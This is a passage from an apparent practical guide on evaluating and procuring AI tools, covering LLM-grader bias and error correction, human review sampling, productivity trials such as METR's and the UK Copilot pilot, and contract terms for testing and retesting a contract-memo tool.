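GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less when grading work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models often favour their own responses. But experts also agreed with each other less about capable models' work, because it is harder to distinguish from a professional's. GDPval's result therefore can't show how much of the grader's lower agreement with experts is due to favouritism.

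Epoch AI's November 2026 tests give more direct evidence from current models, which preferred their own output to better work by people. But this preference doesn't always decide the outcome. *EnterpriseClawBench* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its grader, and GPT-5.5 still came first, ahead of every Claude model.

Choosing a grader from another company is sensible, but it doesn't remove other biases. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade six models from other companies, and its rubric scores were too high for the best models and too low for the weakest.

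### Where automated grading works

Automated grading works best when the answer is short and the grader is given the correct one. Hua and colleagues found close agreement between a grader and human markers under these conditions. Switching the grader from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-4o-mini also made little difference, changing every model's average accuracy on one multiple-choice test by less than one point.

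Giving a grader the correct answer does not always make it reliable. Subasic and colleagues also tested graders that compared short answers with a known correct one, and changing the wording altered the models' positions in the ranking in 43% of comparisons. This may be only because the four models' scores were close. The graders in that test also gave ratings from 1 to 5, whereas Hua and colleagues asked only whether the answer matched. That difference and the *JudgeSense* result on merged ratings are good reasons to ask graders narrow yes-or-no questions.

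Automated graders seem to be reliable when they can settle the question from the text in their prompt. They become unreliable when they have to operate software, judge a visual design or decide what an expert would expect to find. Most real deliverables need both kinds of check, so the buyer can use automated graders for the first kind and human reviewers for the second.

| Check on a renewal memo | Who can do it |
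|---|---|
| Does the notice date match the analyst's answer? | Automated grader |
| Does the memo mention the 8% price increase? | Automated grader, if an analyst has listed it |
| Does clause 14.6 exist? | A simple text search, or a grader with the full contract |
| Does the recommendation follow from the facts? | Analyst |
| Is something important missing that nobody listed? | Analyst |

Preparing an answer key for each contract takes an analyst's time, but the manufacturer can reuse the key to test every tool and every new version. The key can't help check a tool's work on contracts that nobody has read yet, which are the ones the manufacturer will use the tool for.

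### Correcting the grader's score

If the buyer knows how often the grader is wrong, it can correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable deliverables that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. The grader's observed rate includes the good work it accepts and the bad work it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

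*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 accepts 25% of a weak tool's memos. The share of memos that are actually acceptable is (0.25 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or about 13%. Out of 1,000 memos, 133 are acceptable, and the grader accepts 120 of them. It also accepts 130 of the 867 bad ones, so more than half of the memos it accepts are bad.

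Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the quality of the work. The same hypothetical grader scores poor tools too high and good ones too low.

| True acceptance rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 13% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 78.5% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% |

It also makes tools look more alike, since a true difference of ten points shows up as 7.5. Even a tool that produced no acceptable work would score 15%.

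The buyer has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from deliverables that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 30% of the outputs. The corrected acceptance rate is zero, and it takes about 200 human-graded examples to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

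With a smaller sample, the formula can be worse than ignoring the grader. Suppose the weak tool has drafted 500 memos and the analysts have time to review 100. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the acceptance rate.

| How the buyer uses the 100 reviews | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Review 100 at random and ignore the grader | ±7 points |
| Review 100 at random, estimate the error rates and apply the formula | ±9 points |
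| Review 100 at random, then adjust the analysts' rate using the grader's verdicts on all 500 | ±6 points |
| Review 50 that the grader accepted and 50 that it rejected, then weight by the size of each group | ±5 points |

The adjustment in the third row is called PPI++. It starts with the analysts' acceptance rate and moves it up or down if the grader accepts a different share of the whole batch than of the reviewed sample. The last method works best here because the grader only sorts the memos, and people decide how many in each group are acceptable. Poor sorting widens the margin but doesn't bias the estimate.

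The formula is attractive when the buyer already knows the grader's error rates from earlier work. The buyer can then correct the score of a new batch without any new reviews, with a margin of about ±5 points. This works only if the error rates have stayed the same.

### Why a new model breaks the correction

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of good deliverables changes, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a deliverable is good or bad. But the errors may also depend on the kind of mistake. A grader that rejects nearly every memo with a blank date may accept most memos with a plausible but wrong date. If a new model makes fewer blatant mistakes and more plausible ones, the grader's specificity falls.

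The Center for AI Safety's figures show such a fall. The grader accepted about 3% of the four earlier models' projects, so it accepted at most about 3% of their bad ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. Even if the grader accepted every good project, it also accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. Its rate of false acceptances therefore rose at least fourfold. Applying the formula with the earlier models' error rates would have left the 17.9% unchanged or raised it.

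*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when people use one set of grader error rates to compare two models. The formula that corrects for grader errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, this value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In maths, the values were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In biology, using shared error rates made the better model appear worse, and the result was a confident one.

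Researchers sometimes still have to apply error rates measured on one kind of case to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. None of the tested pairs had two human-written comments, and the researchers call their assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. A seller who quotes a corrected score should be equally open about where the error rates came from.

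### Rechecking with a fresh sample

When the seller changes the model, the prompts or the harness, the buyer can recheck the grader in four steps:

1. Run the new version on a fresh batch of contracts and let the grader sort the memos.
2. Pick memos at random from both the accepted and the rejected group, and have analysts review them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Calculate the acceptance rate from the analysts' verdicts, weighted by the size of each group.
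4. Recalculate sensitivity and specificity with the same weights, and compare them with the old values.

Reviewing only the accepted memos would save time, but it can't show how many good ones the grader throws away.

Suppose the weak tool gets a new model and the grader now accepts 200 of 500 memos, or 40%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a true rate of 33%, up from 13%. The analysts review 50 accepted memos and find 19 good ones, then review 50 rejected memos and find one good one.

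| Grader's verdict | Memos | Good memos in the sample of 50 | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 200 | 19 | 76 | 124 |
| Rejected | 300 | 1 | 6 | 294 |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 82 | 418 |

The estimated acceptance rate is 82 out of 500, or about 16%, so the tool may not have improved. The grader rejected an estimated 294 of the 418 bad memos, which puts its specificity at about 70%, down from 85%. The buyer should stop using the old error rates and read the bad memos that the grader accepted to see what kind of fault it now misses. If someone rewrites the grader's prompt to catch those faults, the new grader needs to be tested on another fresh sample.

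The buyer also needs to recheck the grader after changing anything about it, including how it is run. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader through a direct connection, it gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt 99.8% of the time. Inside an agent harness that sent the items in batches of 50, it did so only 68.4% of the time.

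## Running a trial in real work and counting the cost of checking

An acceptance rate shows how many of the tool's memos are usable, but the head of procurement also needs to know how much work the tool saves. In the demonstration, someone typed a request and a finished memo appeared, which implied about 5 minutes of an analyst's time per memo. That estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the memo.

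### How long a memo takes

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a renewal memo by hand. With the tool, the analyst spends 5 minutes gathering the files and writing the request, 15 minutes reviewing the draft, and another 40 repairing it if it isn't acceptable. The average time in minutes is therefore 5 + 15 + 40 × the share of memos rejected. (All the times and costs for the memo tool are invented, like its acceptance rates.)

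| Contracts | Memos rejected | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 22 minutes |
| Exceptions | 60% | 44 minutes |
| The real mix, 70% routine and 30% exceptions | 21.5% | 28.6 minutes |

For 300 contracts, the memos take 300 hours by hand and 143 with the tool. Halving the work is a good result, but a manager who planned for the 25 hours implied by the demonstration would be 118 hours short.

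Review takes 15 of the 28.6 minutes. A tool that made no errors would save the 8.6 minutes of repairs, but review would take just as long until the department trusted the tool enough to check less.

For exceptions, the tool is slower than writing the memo by hand if the average repair takes more than about 67 minutes. Repairs could easily take that long when an analyst has to reread the whole contract and undo a recommendation based on an invented clause.

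### When skipping the review pays

Skipping the review saves 15 minutes on every memo and 40 minutes of repairs on the 21.5% that are faulty, an average of 23.6 minutes per memo. But those faulty memos then reach the manager unrepaired. If the review catches every fault, skipping it saves time overall only when a faulty memo creates less than about 110 minutes of work (23.6/0.215).

The break-even cost is the review time divided by the share of memos in which the review catches a fault, plus the repair time. It is 65 minutes for exceptions. For routine memos it is 340 minutes, because the analyst reads 20 drafts to find one bad one. If reviewers catch only 70% of the bad memos, the break-even cost for the whole mix rises to about 140 minutes.

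A fault in a supplier's address costs far less than this. The Northmere memo's faults could cost far more, since the overlooked price clause alone allows an increase of €32,800 a year. The buyer has to average over both kinds of fault. If one faulty memo in 50 leads to a loss of that size and the other 49 lead to none, the average loss is €656 per faulty memo. That is still about 13 hours of an analyst's time at €50 an hour, so the department should keep the review.

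### What satisfied users can't tell a buyer

Asking the analysts whether they like the tool can't replace this measurement. The British Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows what such a survey misses, because the department also watched some people work. It gave 1,000 staff a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word and Excel, from October to December 2024. In the survey, 72% of respondents were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. But only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those had volunteered for the pilot.

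Microsoft's usage figures show that about 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week, and that each user averaged just over one action per working day. Usage counts can show that nobody wants a tool, but not whether its results were good. An analyst who asks four times before getting a usable memo looks more active than one who gets it on the first attempt.

The evaluators also asked people how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent on it as a loss.

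| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The second correction can understate the benefit, because an extra task may be worth doing. But it shows how much of a reported saving can come from work that nobody would otherwise have done.

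To check the diaries, the evaluators watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five colleagues do them without it. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
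| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

With so few people, one person's skill could explain any of these differences. But the Excel result is still a warning, because diary writers had been satisfied with at least 74% of their data-analysis tasks and thought they had saved time. A trial also needs to measure accuracy as well as time, because Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate.

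The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But it had collected little data on this question, so it could have missed a real gain.

A later evaluation by the Department for Work and Pensions was more favourable. Copilot users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the department hadn't allocated licences at random or measured anything beforehand, so the users may have differed from the start. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) also measures the quality of Copilot's output by asking users. Scientific staff at first rated it lower than administrative staff did, but a survey can't show whether they received worse output or had higher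 standards.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also be wrong about their own speed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. They recorded how long they took, including time spent on changes that a colleague asked for after reviewing the code.

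| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers had logged the times used to measure the effect themselves, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. They had forecast fairly well which tasks would take long, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for speed.

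The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had strict standards. The main models they used, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The 19% slowdown is an old result, but it is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how fast they were.

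METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, shows how hard this has become. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. The returning developers' result reversed, from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes it as essentially unchanged.

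METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

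Self-reported gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some optional work very quick to do. For example, a researcher might quickly build a chart page that would have taken days by hand but was never worth that much time.

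Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

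Counting output is an unreliable way to measure productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this means each researcher's effective output more than doubled, though colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before, which only a review can establish. Epoch AI adds that such figures give an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less.

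### Work that colleagues have to finish

An analyst who forwards an unchecked memo saves time, but the manager may lose more. The same may be happening in software companies. *Vibe Coding* reports activity data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A trial therefore has to count the reviewers' time too, although these growth rates don't show that the teams lost more time than they gained.

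"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed US desk workers in September 2025, and about 40% said they had received some in the past month. BetterUp estimates that each incident takes two hours to resolve and that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

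Those cost figures are inconsistent as stated. For 10,000 employees, $186 a month comes to about $22 million a year. The total is close to $9 million only if the $186 applies to just the 40% who received workslop. Most accounts also give the sample size as 1,150, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports 1,004.

The survey asked about work that respondents *believed* was AI-generated, and nobody inspected that work. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) points out that the survey didn't ask about poor work by people or good work by AI. A colleague who sends a bad AI report might have written a bad one without AI, so the survey can't show whether AI raises or lowers productivity. BetterUp also isn't a neutral party, since it sells workplace training and its chief executive co-wrote the articles about the findings.

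The senders' answers are probably more reliable, because people have little reason to invent an admission of poor work. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality at least some of the time. According to BetterUp, later surveys extended the sample to nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK, and 44% of the Canadian desk workers reported receiving workslop. The larger sample doesn't supply the missing comparison.

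### Do 95% of corporate AI pilots fail?

In August 2025 a claim spread that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* that only about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". The magazine's AI newsletter (Fortune, 2025) soon cautioned that the research had not found exactly what the headline claimed.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab, gives the share of organisations that reached each stage. It draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects.

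| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The failure rate was 75% among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, but only 20% among those that piloted a general-purpose one.

Even these rates are rough. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. An implementation counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. Elsewhere the report describes the same 5% as tools that reached production and as pilots "extracting millions in value", which are different standards. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate".

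The report also didn't include a review of the tools' work, and financial return is a poor substitute for one. One manufacturing executive told the interviewers, "We're processing some contracts faster, but that's all that has changed." The tool may have handled those contracts well without visibly changing the company's profit.

The memo tool could end up in the same position. Saving 157 hours on 300 contracts is worth €7,850 at €50 an hour, so the buyer would lose money on a licence costing €10,000 a year. With 3,000 contracts and memos of the same quality, the time saved would be worth €78,500. The return also depends on what people do with that time. In the Copilot evaluation, some used it for more strategic work and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A tool can also look profitable for a year before anyone discovers the wrong notice dates in its memos. The buyer needs to measure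 both quality and financial return, but should first establish whether the memos are usable.

### A trial with the manufacturer's contracts

The head of procurement can measure the time and quality together by running the tool on contracts that are actually due for renewal:

1. List the contracts due in the next few months and mark each as routine or an exception. Draw 80 at random from each group.
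2. Have the analysts forecast the time each memo will take, then use a random draw to assign half of each group to the tool and half to writing by hand. Nobody may swap or withdraw a contract afterwards.
3. Record the minutes spent on setup, review and repair, and keep counting until the manager has accepted the memo.
4. Give the manager every memo in the same layout, without saying how the analyst wrote it. The manager records whether it was good enough to act on and how long any questions or corrections took.
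5. Have a second analyst, who also doesn't know how the memo came about, check a random share of the accepted memos against the contract files.
6. Compare the two groups as originally assigned, even if an analyst gave up on the tool and wrote the memo by hand.

The manager's verdict matters because the manager has to use the memo, but step 5 is needed to catch faults like Northmere's wrong notice date. Step 6 is needed because analysts will probably give up on the tool when a contract is difficult, and moving those contracts to the other group would make the tool look faster than it is.

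Contracts should be assigned at random, with each analyst working on some with the AI and some without it. Assigning people at random works less well because, with only five analysts, one very fast colleague could decide the result. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who studied a technical subject with AI did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at eliciting and checking the AI's answers predicted who benefited, while prior knowledge and grades did not. Some of the less skilled users may have done worse with AI. The participants were studying rather than doing a job, but the result is a good reason to include analysts who didn't volunteer and to look at each person's times separately.

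With 40 contracts in each of the four sets, and times that typically vary by about 25 minutes around their average, the margin of error for the difference in time is about 11 minutes. That is small enough to detect the expected savings of 38 minutes on routine memos and 16 on exceptions. The trial also needs a rule for waiting time, because analysts may do something else while the tool runs. Developers in METR's study found it hard to record their hours when they did this. The simplest rule is to count only the time the analyst spends working on the memo and to record the total delay separately.

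If there are enough contracts, the trial should also include the manufacturer's existing general-purpose assistant. A lawyer interviewed for *The GenAI Divide* preferred ChatGPT for drafting even though the firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool.

At the end, the analysts can also estimate how much time they saved. If their estimate is far from the measured figure, the department has reason to put less trust in the next satisfaction survey.

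### Using the tool for routine memos only

If the trial confirms the invented times, the department would save the most time by using the tool for everything, because even exceptions take 44 minutes with it instead of 60. If analysts write the exceptions by hand, the average for the whole workload rises from 28.6 minutes to 33.4.

The argument for leaving out exceptions depends on the faults that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of faulty memos, 18% of the tool's memos on exceptions still reach the manager with a fault, compared with 1.5% of those on routine contracts. Suppose that 5% of the analysts' own memos on exceptions are faulty too. The tool then adds 13 faulty memos per 100 exceptions. It saves about 23.2 minutes on each exception, slightly more than before because analysts don't repair the faults they miss. Dividing 23.2 minutes by 0.13 gives about three hours, so the tool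 is worth using on exceptions only if each extra faulty memo does less harm than losing three hours of work.

For routine memos, the break-even point is about 43 hours lost per faulty memo, even if the analysts never make a mistake by hand. So if a faulty memo leads to an average loss of between three and 43 hours, the best policy is to use the tool for routine contracts only. The earlier estimate of 13 hours falls in this range. The 300 memos would then take about 167 hours, which is 24 more than with the tool for everything but 133 fewer than by hand.

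Some evidence from programming suggests that sorting tasks this way helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The selection problems in that trial affect both figures, so they are only weak evidence that users can predict where a tool will help.

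The policy works only if the department can recognise an exception before the tool drafts the memo. An exception can look routine if its amendment is attached to an old email. If the department misses one exception in ten, the share of bad drafts among the supposedly routine memos rises from 5% to about 7%. A cautious rule would send a contract to an analyst if it has more than one document, if the purchasing records mention an amendment, or if its value is above a set limit. The rule would also send the analyst some routine contracts, each of which would take 38 minutes longer.

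## Writing the test into the contract and repeating it after purchase

The trial measured the tool as it was then, but the seller can change it once the contract is signed. The contract can hold the seller to the measured quality if it states how the analysts will test the memos and what happens if too many are bad. The head of procurement could ask for these terms, which are invented like the rest of the example.

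| Term | For the memo tool |
|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Before the manufacturer pays the full fee, the tool drafts memos for the 100 held-out contracts, and the analysts review them against the agreed standard |
| Minimum acceptance rate | 80% for the whole mix of contracts, with a rule for results within the margin of error |
| Outputs and logs | The manufacturer gets every memo, including those from failed runs, and a record of the files the tool opened |
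| Notice | The seller gives 60 days' notice of a new model and reports any other change that could affect the memos |
| Right to retest | The manufacturer can repeat the test after any change, while the old version is still running |
| Remedy | The seller has 30 days to fix a failing tool, which then faces a fresh test. If it fails again, the manufacturer can leave and recover the unused part of the fee |

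A department that uses the tool only for routine contracts should ask for a higher minimum, because the hypothetical tool already produces acceptable memos for 95% of those contracts.

The logs help the seller find what to repair. If a memo wrongly gives 30 January as Northmere's notice date, the tool may never have opened the amendment, or it may have opened it and misread it. The memo looks the same either way, but the seller would have to fix the file search in the first case and the model or its instructions in the second.

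### Where to set the pass mark

With 50 routine contracts and 50 exceptions, the test has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the buyer and vendor have to agree who bears the risk of an unlucky sample.

| Measured rate needed to pass | What happens |
|---|---|
| 74% | A tool with a true rate of 80% nearly always passes, but one with a true rate of 74% passes half the time |
| 80% | A tool with a true rate of 80% passes half the time |
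| 86% | A tool with a true rate of 80% almost never passes, and one with a true rate of 86% fails half the time |

Sellers will prefer a pass mark of 74% and buyers one of 86%. As a compromise, the tool could pass at 86% or above and fail below 74%. If it scores in between, the analysts would test another 100 contracts, and the combined rate would have to reach 80%. The invented tool, with its true rate of 78.5%, would need the extra contracts about nine times in ten. Even 200 contracts leave a margin of about four points, so a tool this close to the minimum can still pass or fail by luck, and the larger test mainly protects both sides from big mistakes.

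### What official guidance asks of buyers

US federal agencies already have to put some of these terms in their contracts. Memorandum M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers contracts and renewals from about the end of September 2025. The OECD (2026) still listed it as US guidance in May 2026. The memorandum binds most agencies but exempts the intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors.

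Agencies must test proposed tools before they buy, "to the greatest extent practicable", and their contracts must let them re-evaluate the tools regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the seller should not have access to it, which in effect requires held-out tasks. An agency may let the seller run the test instead, but must then monitor it closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Vought also encourages agencies to make sellers meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails.

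The memorandum sets no minimum acceptance rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to read the outputs. So an agency could meet the testing requirements with an automated score on well-chosen data and still miss a clause the model invented.

A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, is more specific about model changes. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from the agency's usual rules, with formal rulemaking to follow, and it binds sellers whose contracts include it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through its terms and recommends that private buyers copy the structure:

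- Before replacing a model, the seller must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The seller must report a material change that makes outputs less accurate or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it.
- The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it.
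- The seller must provide a summary of recorded steps, including the sources the system retrieved, as far as the system records them.

The seven days start when the seller notices the problem, so the buyer may hear of it late. A department that drafts 250 memos a month would produce nearly 60 more in that week. The clause describes the summary of recorded steps as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the summary could still show whether the memo tool opened an amendment.

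Private buyers should also check whether their negotiated terms override the seller's standard ones if the two conflict. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. Without a similar term, an analyst who clicks "I agree" on first login might weaken the manufacturer's right to test.

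The technical guidance on testing is voluntary. NIST published AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It is mainly for technical staff and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

The UK and the EU both belong to NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's July 2026 guidance covers evaluation, not procurement. It asks evaluators to review detailed results and identify errors, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But the guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't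 cover how to build new tests, interpret results or evaluate agents, and a buyer of the memo tool needs help with all three.

| Document | Is it binding? | Must the buyer inspect outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Yes, for most US federal agencies | It requires testing, but no explicit reading of outputs |
| GSA's clause | Yes, for sellers whose contracts include it | It gives the government a right to run automated tests |
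| NIST AI 800-2, draft | No | No, it covers automated benchmarks |
| International network's guidance | No | It recommends reviewing detailed results |

A buyer who follows any of these documents should therefore also require a competent person to read a random sample of the work.

### What sellers object to

Reviewing 100 memos takes 50 hours and costs €2,500 at €50 an hour, a quarter of the price of the hypothetical €10,000 licence. The seller also has to keep an old version running and answer questions about the results. The manufacturer could pay for the first test and any retest the tool passes, and the seller could pay for any retest it fails. This would give the manufacturer a reason not to demand retests over trivial changes.

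Sellers may also complain that the test is unrepresentative. The complaint is fair if the analysts pick the 20 contracts that gave them the most trouble. The buyer can answer most of it by choosing contracts at random from a list both sides have agreed on, or by weighting the results by the real shares of routine contracts and exceptions. The seller should see the written standard before the test and the rejected memos afterwards. If it disputes a rejection, a reviewer whom both sides accept can decide without knowing which side the verdict favours.

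The hardest objection is that the buyer controls the files and the requests. Suppose the analysts reject 14 of 50 memos, four of them because nobody uploaded an amendment. Counting those four against the seller would be unfair, but dropping them would remove some of the hardest contracts from the test. The analysts can instead supply the missing amendments and run the tool again. If three of the new memos are acceptable, the seller's rate is 39 out of 50, or 78%. The department should also record the original 72%, because that is the share of acceptable memos its staff received in the first run.

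GSA's clause makes an allowance for sellers that depend on a model another company controls. If the developer retires the model, the seller must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Zava suggests that buyers ask for the developer's original notice so they can check the seller's dates.

GSA's negotiations show which other compromises sellers seek. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to a draft of the clause, though many of the objections concerned open-source AI and political neutrality. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protections for sellers in the June draft, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix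 a problem before the government ends the contract for cause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause caps a seller's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But the final clause also lets the government suspend a tool at any time, whereas the June draft let it suspend a tool until the seller had dealt with performance problems.

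A private seller will probably want a cap on its liability too. If the memo tool's seller capped total compensation at 25% of the licence fee, the manufacturer could recover at most €2,500, while the price clause missing from the Northmere memo could cost €32,800 in a year. The remedy gives the seller a reason to fix the tool, but the manufacturer still has to review the memos.

### Why a passed test expires

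The model's developer may retire it after purchase. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. A seller who took the full five business days to pass on this 61-day notice would have left the buyer 54 days to test the replacement. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November too, so a buyer who relied on it would have had to rebuild the test at the same time.

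The replacement may be better on average and still fail on contracts that the old model handled, especially if the seller tuned the prompts for the old model. The seller can also change the harness without announcing it, and might, for example, have the tool read fewer pages of each file to cut costs. The analysts' requests change too, as they find shortcuts or new people join.

The acceptance rate can fall even if the tool stays the same, because the work can change. The invented tool's acceptance rate is 78.5% when 30% of contracts are exceptions. If the manufacturer buys a competitor with untidy contracts and the share of exceptions rises to 45%, the rate falls to 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.40, or about 70%. The seller isn't at fault for this drop, which is another reason to record separate rates for exceptions and other contracts.

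### A retesting routine

The manufacturer's 300 renewals a year produce only about 25 memos a month, so collecting 50 would take two months. The rest of this example assumes a larger group with 3,000 renewals a year, or 250 a month.

1. Set aside 40 of the 100 contracts from the acceptance test as a fixed regression set. Run them every month and after every known change, with the same files and requests, and check the memos against the existing answer keys.
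2. Each month, draw 50 memos at random from the real work and review them in full.
3. When the model changes, repeat the full test on 100 fresh contracts. Run the old and new versions on the same contracts and compare acceptance rates, time and cost before the old one disappears.

All these tests should use the product that the analysts use, and Zava recommends trying this during the pilot.

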